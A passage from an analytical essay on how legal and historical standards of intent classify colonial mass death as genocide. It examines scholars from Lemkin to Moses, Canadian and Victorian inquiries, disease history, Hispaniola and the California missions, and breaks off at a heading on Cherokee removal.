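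When the statute was new, Greenawalt noticed that Article 30 might also settle the dispute over genocide if it counts awareness as intent. He also saw the likely reply, that the history of the crime gives genocide its own standard. Ambos's distinction suggests another difficulty. Article 30 applies to the material elements of a crime, such as the deaths of the victims. The destruction of the group is not a material element, because the crime is complete without it. So under Article 30, B's awareness can count as intent to kill people without counting as intent to destroy their group.

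Using extermination as a substitute would still leave out some deaths. A government that exports grain during a famine, or lets ranchers occupy hunting grounds, may know that people will starve and yet not be conducting an attack on them. Martin notes that states are only now developing a convention on crimes against humanity. A state that wants to bring another before the International Court of Justice over mass killing therefore has a strong reason to call it genocide, since the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction and no matching treaty exists for extermination. This is a good argument for the new convention, but it gives historians no reason to widen the word "genocide", because they don't need a court's jurisdiction to judge an official who died two centuries ago.

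A more serious complaint is that extermination leaves out the group. Martin contrasts Lemkin, who wanted to protect groups, with the lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, who focused on atrocities against individuals. If a people of 10,000 dies out, its language and way of life disappear too, and a count of 10,000 killings does not record that. But a historian can say that B exterminated a people, and describe everything that was lost with them, without saying that he was trying to destroy the group.

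### Marcus's famine crimes

The American legal writer David Marcus proposed a scale in 2003 that gives more attention to the officials whom Article 30 leaves out. In "Famine Crimes in International Law", he divided governments' responsibility for famine into four degrees:

| Degree | The government's conduct |
|---|---|
| First | It deliberately uses hunger to kill people |
| Second | It causes a famine through its policies and recklessly continues them after learning that people are starving |
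| Third | It is indifferent, and does not respond to mass hunger although it has the means |
| Fourth | It is incompetent or corrupt, and cannot respond effectively |

Marcus wanted international law to treat the first two degrees as crimes. He could condemn a government over a famine without first deciding whether the famine was genocide, and regardless of whether the government had starved a minority or its own majority.

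Marcus's scale measures a government's role in causing a famine as well as its state of mind. This is why he places indifference below recklessness, even though an indifferent person can care less about the victims than a reckless one does. Governments in the second degree have caused the famine, while those in the third have failed to relieve one that may have started with a drought. A colonial government could do both, if it took a people's land because it did not care about them and then ignored the hunger that followed. Under Marcus's scale, such a government belongs in the second degree once it knows about the starvation and continues anyway. The indifference that led it to continue does not make the crime less serious.

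### The five officials under each standard

Suppose now that the 10,000 people sent to the valley are an entire people, that the colony targeted them as part of a wider campaign of removal, and that Official A wanted them dead because of the group they belonged to. Marcus wrote about hunger, but his distinctions carry over to fever well enough. The labels for their original orders would be as follows:

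| Official | Purpose standard | Greenawalt | Ireland | Extermination under Article 30 | Marcus's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (purpose) | Genocide | Genocide | Genocide | Yes | First degree |
| B (knowledge) | Not genocide | Genocide | Genocide | Probably | Second degree |
| C (recklessness) | Not genocide | Not genocide | Genocide, if the group's partial destruction was probable | No | Second degree, if he continues once people are dying |
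| D (negligence) | Not genocide | Not genocide | Genocide, if "should know" has its ordinary meaning | No | Third or fourth degree |
| E (blameless accident) | Not genocide | Not genocide | Not genocide | No | None |

Ambos would judge all five the same way as under the purpose standard, because each of them gave the order. He would differ about the soldiers who marched people to the valley for A, finding them guilty of genocide if they knew what A was trying to do, even if they hated the work.

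If E keeps people in the valley after the first 500 deaths, understanding that thousands more will die, he is in B's position. Under Greenawalt's test, he commits genocide from that point on, although his original order was innocent.

Where D falls on Marcus's scale depends on why he never asked about fever. He probably belongs in the third degree if he took a doctor's advice before choosing a site for his own barracks, and in the fourth if his own garrison caught the fever too.

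## How genocide scholars judge colonial death without a proven plan

Historians can define genocide more broadly than courts do, and many draw on Raphael Lemkin. In 1944 he wrote that genocide has two phases. The oppressor first destroys a group's "national pattern", meaning its way of life as a people, and then imposes his own, either on the survivors who remain or on the land after removing the group and settling there.

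That is close to a description of colonisation, as Lemkin intended. In *Raphael Lemkin as historian of genocide in the Americas*, McDonnell and Moses (2005) found a list in his unpublished papers of 41 cases for a history of genocide, including the Aztecs, the Incas, the Tasmanians and the Herero. According to *Genocide and Global and/or World History*, he had almost finished the book when he died in 1959, but publishers were not interested.

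### What Lemkin meant by intent

Lemkin studied each case under the same headings, which covered physical, biological and cultural methods of destruction and the intent and motives of the people he called "genocidists". In Spanish America he found massacres, deadly forced labour, the separation of families and the destruction of temples. He found no coordinated plan, but he still called the destruction genocide because he saw an intent to destroy in particular places and could identify who had it. He thought the royal administrators were perhaps the most guilty, since they had orders from Spain to stop the abuses but owned slaves themselves.

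Lemkin's idea of intent was looser than a modern court's. He wrote that in some cases the Spaniards intended "wilful destruction" of a group or its culture, while in others they intended only their own gratification, "with complete disregard for the group". The second case describes culpable indifference, and Lemkin included it in a chapter on genocide. McDonnell and Moses think his distinction between intent and motive is almost circular, and the chapter is an unfinished draft, which makes it weak evidence. But he evidently did not think that a historian had to prove hostility in every case.

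The draft chapters have two serious faults. Lemkin took most of his facts from Bartolomé de las Casas, a sixteenth-century friar who was petitioning for better treatment of Indigenous people and exaggerated the numbers to impress his readers. Lemkin also mentioned disease only once in his chapters on the Americas, in connection with the Maya, although it was the main cause of death. McDonnell and Moses doubt that he would have dismissed the epidemics as accidents, given how much harm he attributed to slavery. In his notes on Tasmania, he blamed many deaths on colonists who had put people used to living outdoors into clothes and houses. Their view is still a guess, and given his interest in intent, he probably would not have called every epidemic genocide.

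### Three historians who require intent

Steven Katz, a historian of the Holocaust, accepts that no other people suffered losses as great as those of Native Americans. But he thinks that microbes caused almost all of the deaths, and that this happened "unwittingly rather than by design". His best evidence is that the epidemics hurt the colonists' own interests, since mine owners wanted workers, officials wanted people to tax and missionaries wanted converts.

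The colonists' self-interest is good evidence that they did not mean to destroy the population, but weaker evidence that they cared whether people lived. An owner protects workers who are hard to replace, but if soldiers can bring him more from the next village, he may find it cheaper to work them to death. Katz also counts only attempts to exterminate a whole group as genocide, whereas under the Convention, intent to destroy part of a group is enough.

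The political scientist Guenter Lewy applied a similar argument to the United States in a 2004 essay in *Commentary*. Friars at the Spanish missions in California had gathered converts into crowded quarters, and a great many died. Lewy rejected other writers' comparison of the missions to Nazi ghettos, arguing that the friars understood little about disease and were sincerely concerned for their converts. He concluded that the fate of Native Americans was "not a crime but a tragedy", though he granted that some massacres might count as genocidal.

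Lewy is probably right that the friars were not trying to destroy anyone. But the missions operated for more than sixty years, and a friar who had buried half his converts could see that living there was killing them, even without a theory of infection. If he sent soldiers to bring back those who ran away, he was at least reckless. Lewy allows only two categories, crime and tragedy, and so treats every wrong short of genocide, including this recklessness, as bad luck.

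In *Ethnic Cleansing and the Indian: The Crime That Should Haunt America* (2014), Gary Clayton Anderson argues that the colonists and the United States wanted Native people off the land and usually relied on treaties, threats and forced removal. Many Native people survived, and no government adopted a policy of killing them all. Anderson thinks "ethnic cleansing" describes this better than "genocide".

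The drafting of the Convention supports his view, since delegates refused in 1948 to make driving people from their homes a separate genocidal act. His view also puts the blame on governments. But, as in *Krstić*, the survival of many people does not rule out an intent to destroy. We also do not have to choose one label for the whole period, because a government may remove one people and try to exterminate the next, or begin with removal and turn to killing when people refuse to go.

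### Stannard and Ostler on disease and violence

David Stannard argued in *American Holocaust* (1992) that nobody can set aside the deaths from disease and judge only the rest. In his view, disease and genocide were "interdependent forces", and the destruction was "neither inadvertent nor inevitable". People who had lost their fields to soldiers were more likely to die when smallpox came, and epidemics left fewer people to defend the next village. McDonnell and Moses add that contagion was especially deadly in slave labour camps and missions, and that colonists kept populations from recovering by taking land and breaking up families. They also warn that the records often do not show how many people disease killed in a given place, or why.

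This is a good answer to anyone who treats "disease" as a complete explanation, but it is about the cause of the deaths and doesn't show that anyone intended them. Stannard also calls the destruction of Native Americans the most massive *act* of genocide in history. An act needs someone to perform it, and the people responsible belonged to rival empires and lived centuries apart.

Jeffrey Ostler makes a narrower claim about the United States in *Surviving Genocide* (2019). He too thinks war, hunger and disease worked together, but he looks for intent in what American leaders said they were entitled to do, and argues that they considered a war of extermination a legitimate option against Native nations that resisted. Thomas Jefferson, for example, wrote to his secretary of war in 1807 that if the United States had to fight a tribe, it would not stop until that tribe was exterminated or driven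 beyond the Mississippi.

Jefferson's "or" made destruction conditional. He preferred that people leave, so a follower of Anderson could cite the same letter as evidence of ethnic cleansing. But a conditional intention is still an intention. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who is ready to kill a driver for refusing to hand over the keys intends to kill, even if the driver hands them over. By that reasoning, a government that means to destroy a people unless they leave intends to destroy them. A threat by itself isn't genocide, though, so Ostler's evidence is strongest for the wars in which American troops attacked towns and burned the winter's food.

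His evidence makes it harder to accept the excuse that officials who considered extermination legitimate would have stopped had they thought of the danger of mass death, though it does not show that every epidemic was part of a genocide.

### Barta and Wolfe on genocide as a structure

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for anyone's intention. The Australian historian Tony Barta argued in "Relations of Genocide" (1987) that we should look instead at the relationship between two peoples. Sheep farmers and Aboriginal hunters could not both live off the same grassland, so once the British decided to fill it with sheep, Aboriginal people were going to die, whatever anyone in London or Sydney hoped. Barta therefore distinguished a genocidal state, such as Nazi Germany, from a genocidal society, whose officials may be trying to protect the people it is destroying.

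The best evidence in Moses's *An antipodean genocide?* (2000) is that benevolent orders made so little difference. In 1787 the British government told Arthur Phillip, the first governor in Sydney, to "conciliate" the local people and to punish anyone who killed them wantonly. Moses quotes these instructions and accepts that Phillip meant well by the standards of the time, but the Aboriginal population still collapsed.

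The anthropologist Patrick Wolfe developed the idea in a 2006 article, "Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native". He argued that settlers who come to stay need land more than labour, so their society keeps finding ways to eliminate the people who own the land. It may kill them or drive them out, but it may also take their children, convert them or divide their common land into private lots. Wolfe called this the "logic of elimination" and wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event". *A Structure, Not an Event* explains that his term "structural genocide" lets scholars study removal, mass killing and assimilation together without ranking them.

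Wolfe supported this by comparing how the United States classified Black and Native people. One Black ancestor was often enough to make a person Black, and under slavery a larger Black population meant more property for slaveholders. For Native people, officials used fractions of "blood" to reduce the number who counted as Native, because fewer Native people meant fewer claims to land. The difference between wanting labour and wanting land explains why the rules had opposite effects, which a general contempt for other races does not.

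The theory fits Australia much better than Mexico or Peru, where the Spanish wanted Indigenous workers and millions died anyway. It is also hard to disprove, because it counts both killing people and sending them to school as elimination. McDonnell and Moses point out that after 200 years Europeans dominated only a strip of North America about 200 miles wide, and that elsewhere Native nations traded, negotiated and played the empires off against each other. Historians can easily miss this if they assume that elimination was always under way.

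Wolfe, more careful than some of his followers, wrote that settler colonialism is inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal. Identifying a case of settler colonialism therefore does not by itself prove genocide.

### Can there be genocide with nobody responsible?

The hardest objection to these accounts is that they allow a genocide for which nobody is to blame. Moses reports Barta's admission that, on his analysis, perhaps no one is directly responsible for the deaths. Moses replies that the word "genocide" was modelled on "homicide", and that genocide is the murder of a group, not its manslaughter or accidental death.

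Two imaginary islands show how much of the objection holds. A ship stops at the first island for water, leaves measles behind and sails away, and half the islanders die. On the second, settlers fence off the only good land, and half the islanders starve over twenty years, although no settler wants them to. Barta can distinguish these cases because only the settlers live off a relationship that is destroying the islanders, so his theory doesn't classify every disaster as genocide. But, as with the five officials, the verdict under his theory is the same whatever the second island's governor thought or did.

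Barta could reply that he is judging the society and not its officials. If a system of land ownership is destroying a people, somebody ought to stop it, even if nobody has yet been found to blame. A structural account may therefore be more useful for preventing deaths than one that requires proof of intent first.

Barta's concept of "relations of genocide" is much less useful for judging people. Moses describes Barta as holding that Australians today still live in such relations with Aboriginal people, because they occupy land taken by force. A refugee who moved to Melbourne in 1980 would then be in the same relationship as a squatter who shot people in 1840. She may owe something to the people whose land she lives on, but "genocide" is a poor name for her part in that relationship. *Political economy of genocide in Australia* acknowledges that few scholars share Barta and Wolfe's implied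 view that genocidal forces still operate there.

A more promising reply is that people eventually learn what a structure does. By the tenth year on the second island, everyone knew what the fences were doing, so a governor who kept them up was to blame for the later deaths, as Official E was after his soldiers reported the first ones. But how far we should blame the governor then depends again on what he knew and chose to do, while the structure explains why he was under pressure to let people starve.

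### Genocidal moments

Moses combines the two approaches. He agrees with Barta that colonisation was bound to kill Aboriginal people in great numbers, but says that this alone "is not genocide". In his view, genocide began at what he calls a genocidal moment, when settlers or officials responded to resistance by deciding to exterminate a group.

He describes how an economy could lead to such a decision. In 1822 Britain cut its duty on Australian wool to a sixth of the duty on German wool. Sheep farming became much more profitable, so settlers moved inland and took the land where Aboriginal people found their food. Aboriginal people fought back, and the settlers, who stood to lose everything, demanded that the government protect them. Officials who had once hoped to share the country then had to choose between the settlers and the Aboriginal people they had promised to protect.

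In 1795 a Captain Peterson regretted having been "forced to destroy" Aboriginal people on the Hawkesbury River near Sydney. He had no doubt that settlers had treated them cruelly, but he thought the settlement needed protection because it supplied the colony with food. The killings were intentional despite his regret, because he used them to protect the farms. Whether the killings were genocidal depends on whether he meant to destroy the local people or only to stop their attacks.

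Whether colonial killing counts as genocide also depends on which group we mean. About 300,000 Aboriginal people lived in Australia in 1788, belonging to hundreds of separate peoples with their own languages. Moses asks us to imagine that Aboriginal people had colonised Europe and tried to exterminate the Slovenians. No European scholar would deny that this was genocide just because the invaders had spared the Irish. He suggests that if each Aboriginal people was a separate group, Australia may have had more genocides than any other country.

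This approach covers only a minority of the deaths. Moses himself attributes most of the deaths to unintended effects of colonisation. Saying only that these were not genocide doesn't establish how far officials were to blame for the deaths of people who starved or fell ill between the massacres.

### California

A historian can show a genocidal moment in California from the state's own accounts. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) covers the period from 1846, when the United States took California from Mexico, to 1873. The Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to about 30,000 between 1846 and 1870. Madley examined each reported killing and concluded that soldiers, militias and vigilantes had killed at least 9,492 people and perhaps as many as 16,094.

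The state raised up to $1.51 million for militia expeditions, and the federal government later repaid much of the cost. In January 1851 the governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature that a "war of extermination" would continue until "the Indian race becomes extinct". He could have been predicting this rather than calling for it, since he said that people must expect it and claimed to regret it. But his government and its successors then paid the men doing the killing, and helping to finance a war of extermination goes beyond foreseeing it.

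The killings account for 8 to 13 percent of the population decline. Disease, hunger and displacement account for much of the rest, and some of those deaths resulted from the campaigns, because people hiding from a militia cannot gather food. This share does not weaken the finding of genocide, because the Convention sets no minimum number killed. But the evidence that the militias meant to destroy Native communities does not prove that every official who let people go hungry had the same intent.

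Scholars now commonly judge one case at a time. Sixteen chapters in the volume edited by Kiernan and colleagues identify genocides by colonists and their leaders in Ireland, North America, Australia and Africa. The editors require that a perpetrator consciously desired a group's destruction, so they do not lower the standard of intent to reach this result. Two further chapters cover mass violence by Indigenous groups, the Iroquois and the Zulu Kingdom.

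However, a method that depends on documents is biased toward killings that someone recorded. California kept records of what it paid its militias, while settlers who shot a family at a waterhole usually wrote nothing down. *There Is No Question of American Indian Genocide* (2018) argues that the legal definition relies on a non-Indigenous model of intent, and proposes giving more weight to acts of witnessing. The question of what the killers wanted remains, but testimony from survivors and their descendants can help to answer it. If several families remember that the riders came back for the children, their accounts are evidence of the riders' aims.

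### Moses's case against the concept

Moses had come to see the concept of genocide itself as a problem by the time he published *The Problems of Genocide* (2021). He argued that treating genocide as the "crime of crimes" makes other ways of killing civilians, such as bombing cities or blockading food, seem less serious. People have also come to expect genocide to look like the Holocaust, which they imagine as driven purely by racial hatred, but governments that kill civilians usually say, and often believe, that they are protecting themselves.

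Moses calls the killers' aim "permanent security", the wish to be safe from future threats as well as present ones. The phrase comes from Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the Nazi killing squads in the Soviet Union. At his trial he said his men had shot Jewish children because the children would grow up to be dangerous. Colonial soldiers who destroyed a whole village so that its people would never attack settlers again reasoned similarly. Moses would make the pursuit of permanent security the central wrong, whether or not the killers wanted to destroy a group.

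This corrects a mistake people make when they excuse massacres because the killers were afraid, but we can correct it without giving up the concept of genocide. Ohlendorf wanted Jewish children dead because they were Jewish. His fear of them was only his motive, so his case would easily meet the Convention's definition of genocide.

Moses's alternative, permanent security, helps to explain frontier massacres and punitive expeditions, but it explains little about the many colonized people who died because they were useful to colonists or because nobody was thinking about them. A mine owner who works people to death for silver is not seeking security, and neither is a rancher whose cattle eat a people's food.

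### How Canada's inquiry found intent

Canada's official inquiries have answered these questions differently. In 2015 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission used the term "cultural genocide" for the policy behind the residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families to assimilate them. Opinio Juris' *The National Inquiry into Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women Final Report* (2019) notes that the commission distinguished cultural genocide from physical and biological genocide and did not frame it as a legal finding. Four years later a second inquiry used the term "genocide" without the qualifier "cultural".

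*A Legal Analysis of Genocide* (2019), by Canada's National Inquiry into Missing and Murdered Indigenous Women and Girls, is the most developed attempt to fit a structural account into the law. Because a state has no mind, the inquiry looked for Canada's intent in its policies, citing the legal scholar William Schabas's view that individuals have specific intent and "States have policy". It treated these policies as a "composite act", a term from the law of state responsibility for a series of acts and omissions that are wrongful when taken together. A composite act can last for centuries and continue under successive governments.

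The inquiry answers the objection that structural genocide has no culprit by naming Canada as the culprit. A state remains responsible for what it did after its officials are gone, just as a company still owes its debts after its directors retire. But the inquiry also had to show an intent to destroy. It concluded that Canada had pursued a continuous policy with "shifting expressed motives" but a steady intention to destroy Indigenous peoples "physically, biologically, and as social units".

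That conclusion depends on the words "social units." If "destroy" includes breaking up a community whose members survive, a policy of assimilation can have genocidal intent. The inquiry relied on German courts, which had read the word this way when they convicted Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb. It also relied on the European Court of Human Rights, which found the German reading reasonable in 2007. International courts have generally required physical or biological destruction. The inquiry acknowledged the disagreement and cited the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment against Vidoje Blagojević in support of a wider view, although appeals judges had overturned his conviction for complicity in genocide.

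If "destroy" doesn't have its wider meaning, the evidence has to show an intent to end lives or births, and some of it is ambiguous. The inquiry cites a historian's statement that in the 1870s the authorities withheld food to "ethnically cleanse" a region for the Canadian Pacific Railway. That is strong evidence of a terrible crime, but under the International Court of Justice's approach, clearing land for a railway could be a reasonable explanation that doesn't involve an intent to destroy. The well-documented incident at Fort Pitt in 1763 also doesn't support the inquiry's much broader claim that colonial troops handed out smallpox blankets throughout the 1700s.

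Omissions are even harder to judge. The inquiry included chronic underfunding of services and the failure to protect women from known killers. Canadian law expressly allows an omission to count as genocide, but indifference could explain these failures, as it could explain Official E's. The evidence of intent would be stronger if officials had refused to give help that required no sacrifice from them.

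The inquiry acknowledged that it was not a court and had not seen all the evidence, but said it had found "serious reasons to believe" that Canada was responsible. The Conversation's *The MMIWG report* judged the inquiry's arguments strong and credited it for not claiming to settle the question. The arguments make a stronger case that Canada should answer for the combined effect of its policies than that it acted with one unchanging purpose.

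### The findings in Victoria

An earlier finding of this kind came in 1997, when an Australian national inquiry into the removal of Aboriginal children concluded that the policy "could properly be labelled 'genocidal'", because its purpose was to raise the children ignorant of their own culture and people. The High Court rejected the claim of genocide in *Kruger* the same year, but it was considering what one ordinance authorised rather than the purpose of the policy.

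The Yoorrook Justice Commission, Australia's first formal truth-telling inquiry, spent four years examining the whole history of Victoria. International IDEA's *Landmark truth-telling inquiry finds Indigenous Australians faced genocide* (2025) reports its conclusion that Aboriginal people there had suffered genocide and crimes against humanity from 1834 onwards. The Independent's *Australia’s first truth-telling inquiry finds British committed genocide of Indigenous people* (2025) lists the grounds, including mass killings, sexual violence and child removal, as well as the destruction of languages and damage to the environment.

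The commission attributed the fall in population to "a coordinated plan of different actions". Those are Lemkin's words from 1944, and his broad concept explains why the commission's list includes damage to language and land. But Lemkin called the Spanish conquest genocide without finding any such plan, so the commission claimed more than his approach needed. A coordinated plan is also hard to reconcile with the commission's own finding that the first occupation of Victoria was illegal, rapid and "largely uncontrolled". Perhaps the coordination came later, when governments took over what squatters had begun. If so, the evidence for a plan should be stronger for the later laws on land and children than for the first years of killing and disease.

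The commissioners disagreed about the official public record, one of the final reports. Godde reports in *Truth-telling inquiry splits on final report findings* that, according to a disclaimer in the record, three of the five had not approved of including the key findings. The three were Anthony North, who used to be a Federal Court judge, Sue-Anne Hunter and Maggie Walter. They gave no reason in the disclaimer and did not say there that they rejected the finding of genocide. They may have objected to a particular finding, to the selection, or to having such a list in the record at all.

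## What colonisers could foresee, and deaths they accepted

Whatever the definition of genocide, historians cannot judge how far officials were to blame for deaths from disease and hunger until they know what those officials could have expected. For most of the colonial period nobody knew that microbes cause disease (Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium only in 1882), but people can know that something kills without knowing how.

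### What Europeans knew about disease

| Date | Development | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1377 | Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) makes travellers from plague areas wait a month before entering the city | Keep infected ships and people away from a healthy population |
| 1546 | The Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro argues that "seeds" of disease pass by touch, on objects or through the air | Treat the clothes and bedding of the sick as dangerous |
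| 1721 | Inoculation with matter from smallpox sores begins in London and Boston | Give people a milder case of smallpox that protects them for life |
| 1798 | Edward Jenner publishes his evidence that cowpox protects against smallpox | Protect people without the risk of starting an outbreak |
| 1803 | Spain sends an expedition to vaccinate people in its American colonies | Protect people thousands of miles from Europe |

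In Boston, Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people during the smallpox epidemic of 1721, and six of them died. Of the roughly 5,900 people who caught the disease naturally, 844 died. Inoculation therefore cut the risk of death from about 14 percent to less than 3 percent, though an inoculated person could still infect others.

These methods worked only against smallpox. A governor in 1838 could not vaccinate anyone against measles or dysentery, but he could avoid crowding people together, give them enough food and let them go home. Many doctors blamed foul air rather than contagion, but they too warned against crowding and filth, so the disagreement about causes is a poor excuse for officials who ignored those dangers.

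Many colonists thought that God sent epidemics. In 1634 John Winthrop, governor of Massachusetts, wrote that smallpox had killed nearly all the Native people nearby and that God had thereby "cleared our title to what we possess". This shows that he welcomed the result, but not that he caused it. Colonists who believed in providence still tried to protect themselves from disease. In 1647 Massachusetts quarantined ships from the West Indies because of a fever in Barbados.

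Colonisers could also blame both overwork and disease for the deaths. Cook (2002), in *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*, describes a report by two Spanish officials who blamed overwork for the loss of the island's people. They added that most had died of diseases that seemed to spare Spaniards, for reasons known only to God.

Early colonists had less reason than later ones to think that Native people were bound to die. *Infectious Disease, Susceptibility, and Race* quotes Philip Vincent, an Englishman who wrote in 1637 that the English and Native people had "the same matter, the same mould". Colonists began to attribute the deaths to race only as the difference in death rates became more striking.

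What officials could foresee depended on when they acted and what they were deciding. A captain who carried smallpox across the Atlantic in 1518 could not have vaccinated his crew, because no vaccine existed, but a colonist who sent hungry men down a mine that year could know that hunger and exhaustion kill. Later officials who moved a people had earlier removals to learn from, so they could not plead inexperience as the first official could.

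### The "virgin soil" account and its critics

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby gave the best-known explanation of why so many Native Americans died. He defined virgin soil epidemics as those that strike people who have never had contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". If this explains nearly all the deaths, the colonists' role was mostly to carry the diseases, and nobody could have prevented the disaster that followed.

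Crosby also stressed hunger and social disruption, but Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, complains that later writers reduced Crosby's account to the claim that Native Americans had "no immunity". That phrase covers at least three possibilities. Native Americans might have lacked genes that helped Europeans resist certain diseases, or lacked the protection that adults get from catching a disease in childhood. Hunger, exhaustion and stress might also have weakened immune systems that were otherwise normal. Colonists had no control over the first two, but often caused the third. Jones therefore thinks that writers who blur these explanations "dodge the question of historical responsibility".

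His best evidence is how much death rates varied. The population of Peru's coast fell to about one fifty-eighth of its original size, while the highlands kept almost a third of theirs. Europeans also died in great numbers when conditions were bad enough. Smallpox killed nearly 40 percent of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and measles killed 40 percent of infected soldiers during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. Climate, rather than what colonists did, may explain part of the difference between the coast and the highlands.

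Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, calculates how far smallpox alone could reduce a population. In one scenario, it infects all 1,000 members of a population and kills half. The survivors are immune, so when it returns ten years later it threatens only the children born since, who make up perhaps a third of the population. Half of them die, leaving 417 people. After six epidemics in fifty years, 202 are left. If the disease instead kills 30 percent of those infected, which is also plausible, 415 are left. Other new diseases would add to the loss, but a population can recover between epidemics if its people have food, land and families.

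Colonists often took away all three. Like Stannard, *Beyond Germs*, a volume edited by Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund (2015), argues that war, enslavement, land seizure and removals made epidemics deadlier, and that blaming germs hides the part Europeans played. Reviewing Kelton's earlier book on the Cherokee, McMillen (2015) agrees that armies and the loss of farmland did much of the damage. *Germs, Genocides, and America's Indigenous Peoples*, by Tai Edwards and Paul Kelton (2020), goes further, arguing that deaths from disease are no ground for denying that genocides took place.

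The critics have not shown how many of the deaths colonists caused. Cook argued in an earlier book that Native people died in similar proportions whatever kind of colony they lived under. Jones himself concedes that the high death rates could reflect either a shared genetic weakness or a shared experience of hunger and upheaval, and that we probably cannot know how much genes contributed. Some diseases also reached communities that colonists had barely disturbed.

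An official who cuts rations during an epidemic can be blamed for knowingly making deaths more likely, even if nobody can later say which patients would have lived. Believing that Native people were unusually vulnerable would not excuse him, because once he had seen an epidemic kill them faster than it killed Europeans, he had more reason to feed them and keep them from crowding together.

### Hispaniola

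Columbus founded a colony in 1493 on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Livi Bacci thinks 200,000 to 300,000 Taíno probably lived there, judging from the land they could farm, the number of their chiefs and the gold they produced. According to Las Casas, 60,000 were left in 1508. Officials counted fewer than 34,000 in 1510 and about 26,000 in 1514. If Livi Bacci's estimate is right, the island lost about nine tenths of its people before the first well-documented smallpox epidemic began in December 1518.

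Cook believes that disease began killing the Taíno much earlier. In a letter that came to light in the 1980s, Columbus mentions smallpox among Taíno travelling with his second fleet in 1493. Cook suggests that the settlers were too ill themselves to record sickness among their neighbours. Livi Bacci accepts that there may have been early epidemics but finds it strange that no friar, official or colonist mentioned one, given how much they wrote. Illness in the 1490s could explain some of the early loss, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in population between 1508 and 1514, when the settlers were well established and still reported no epidemic.

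Forced labour could have caused much of the decline in the Taíno population. Under the *encomienda* system, colonists received groups of Taíno who had to work for them. Livi Bacci gives the example of 150,000 Taíno and 3,000 Spaniards, each of whom consumed three times as much as a Taíno. Of the Taíno, 12,000 mined gold and another 12,000 had to grow their food. Together these demands took the equivalent of 36 percent of what the rest of the population needed to live on, and the Taíno had little surplus. With ten times as many Taíno, the figure would have been only 3 percent. Scholars who assume a population of millions therefore make forced labour look harmless and have to explain the decline by epidemics.

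The colonists knew that the work was killing people. *Burgos, Laws of* quotes a 1511 sermon in which the friar Antonio de Montesinos told them that their victims fell ill from overwork, "or rather you kill them" for gold. A count in 1514 listed only 1,592 young children among 25,303 people. In 1517 three Jeronymite friars, sent by the regent of Castile to govern the island, held an inquiry into how to preserve its population. Pedro Mexia, a Franciscan, told them that 20,000 Taíno could become 100,000 in twenty years if they were free, but that fewer than 2,000 would survive under the *encomienda*. He was right about the outcome, though smallpox contributed to it.

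Another witness, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, said that Taíno women who had married Spaniards and did no hard work were dying too. That supports Cook's view, but Ayllón wanted the grants of labour made permanent, so he had a reason to play down the effects of work.

Mexia proposed freeing the Taíno and collecting tribute from them instead. The crown had already tried to limit gold mining to five months a year, followed by forty days' rest, through the Laws of Burgos of 1512, according to RallyPoint's *The Laws of Burgos were made public today in 1512*. Witnesses described men spending up to ten months a year in the mines. The Jeronymites later took Taíno workers away from courtiers who lived in Spain, but at first let judges and royal officials keep theirs because the workers were part of their pay.

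In January 1519 the Jeronymites reported that smallpox had killed almost a third of the Taíno. They warned the king that if it lasted two more months there would be no gold that year, and asked him to authorise the import of African slaves.

The deaths were expensive for Spain. King Ferdinand had written in 1511 that the people of the Indies were its whole wealth. But the loss to the colony as a whole did not give each colonist a reason to stop driving his workers so hard. A colonist who feared losing them in the next redistribution had a reason to get as much gold out of them as he could first, and colonists could also bring in captives from other islands.

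Colonists who kept people in the mines on these terms were clearly reckless from 1511 at the latest, because Montesinos had told them what they were doing. By 1517 the officials responsible for the system probably knew that it was killing people, though this is less certain because their witnesses disagreed about the cause of the deaths. Smallpox arrived by accident. The Jeronymites had just gathered people into some thirty villages, partly to protect them, and this may have helped the disease to spread.

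The crown could act on reports of deaths when it chose to. Sacramento State's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* records that after hearing that pearl fishing was killing people, the crown made it a capital offence to take free Indigenous people to the fisheries. By then, very few Taíno were left on Hispaniola.

### The California missions

Franciscan friars founded 21 missions in California between 1769 and 1823. They recorded baptisms and burials, so historians know more about death there than in most colonies. The Franciscan historian Zephyrin Engelhardt counted about 88,000 baptisms and 64,000 deaths by the end of 1832. In *Children of Coyote, Missionaries of Saint Francis* (2005), Steven Hackel found that 37 percent of babies born at one mission, San Carlos, died before their first birthday, and that 43 percent of those who survived infancy died before they were five. In European villages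 at the time, a fifth or a quarter of infants commonly died.

Dysentery, tuberculosis and syphilis killed people steadily, and in 1806 measles killed about a quarter of the converts around San Francisco Bay. The friars had no vaccine for any of these diseases. But they locked unmarried women and girls into crowded dormitories at night, and soldiers brought back people who ran away.

The friars and the governors knew the missions were deadly. In the 1790s Governor Diego de Borica blamed the deaths on heavy work, poor food and filthy dormitories. Runaways from the San Francisco mission told investigators in 1797 that they had fled hunger, beatings and deaths in their families. In 1820 the head of the missions, Mariano Payeras, wrote to his superiors that people who had been healthy in the wild grew weak, sickened and died once they took up mission life.

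The friars had an alternative within the mission system. At San Diego and San Luis Rey, where the fields could not feed everyone in one place, they let many converts go on living in their own villages. Friars elsewhere could have stopped locking people in at night or let runaways go. Borica pressed for better treatment, but most missions kept the dormitories and replaced the dead with converts from further inland.

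A mission lost a worker with every death, and after 1810, when war in Mexico cut off supplies, the garrisons depended on mission crops too. But the friars believed that a child who died after baptism went to heaven, and this mattered more to them than the lost worker. This makes it hard to call them indifferent in the ordinary sense. Many cared a great deal about their converts, but they valued salvation above survival and made that choice for people who had tried to leave.

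By the late 1790s the friars who ran the missions were at least reckless. In 1820 Payeras knew that mission life would keep causing deaths, since he described them as its regular result. Both judgements are fairly firm because they rest on what officials and friars wrote at the time. It is much harder to say what a friar in the early 1770s should have expected.

### Cherokee removal

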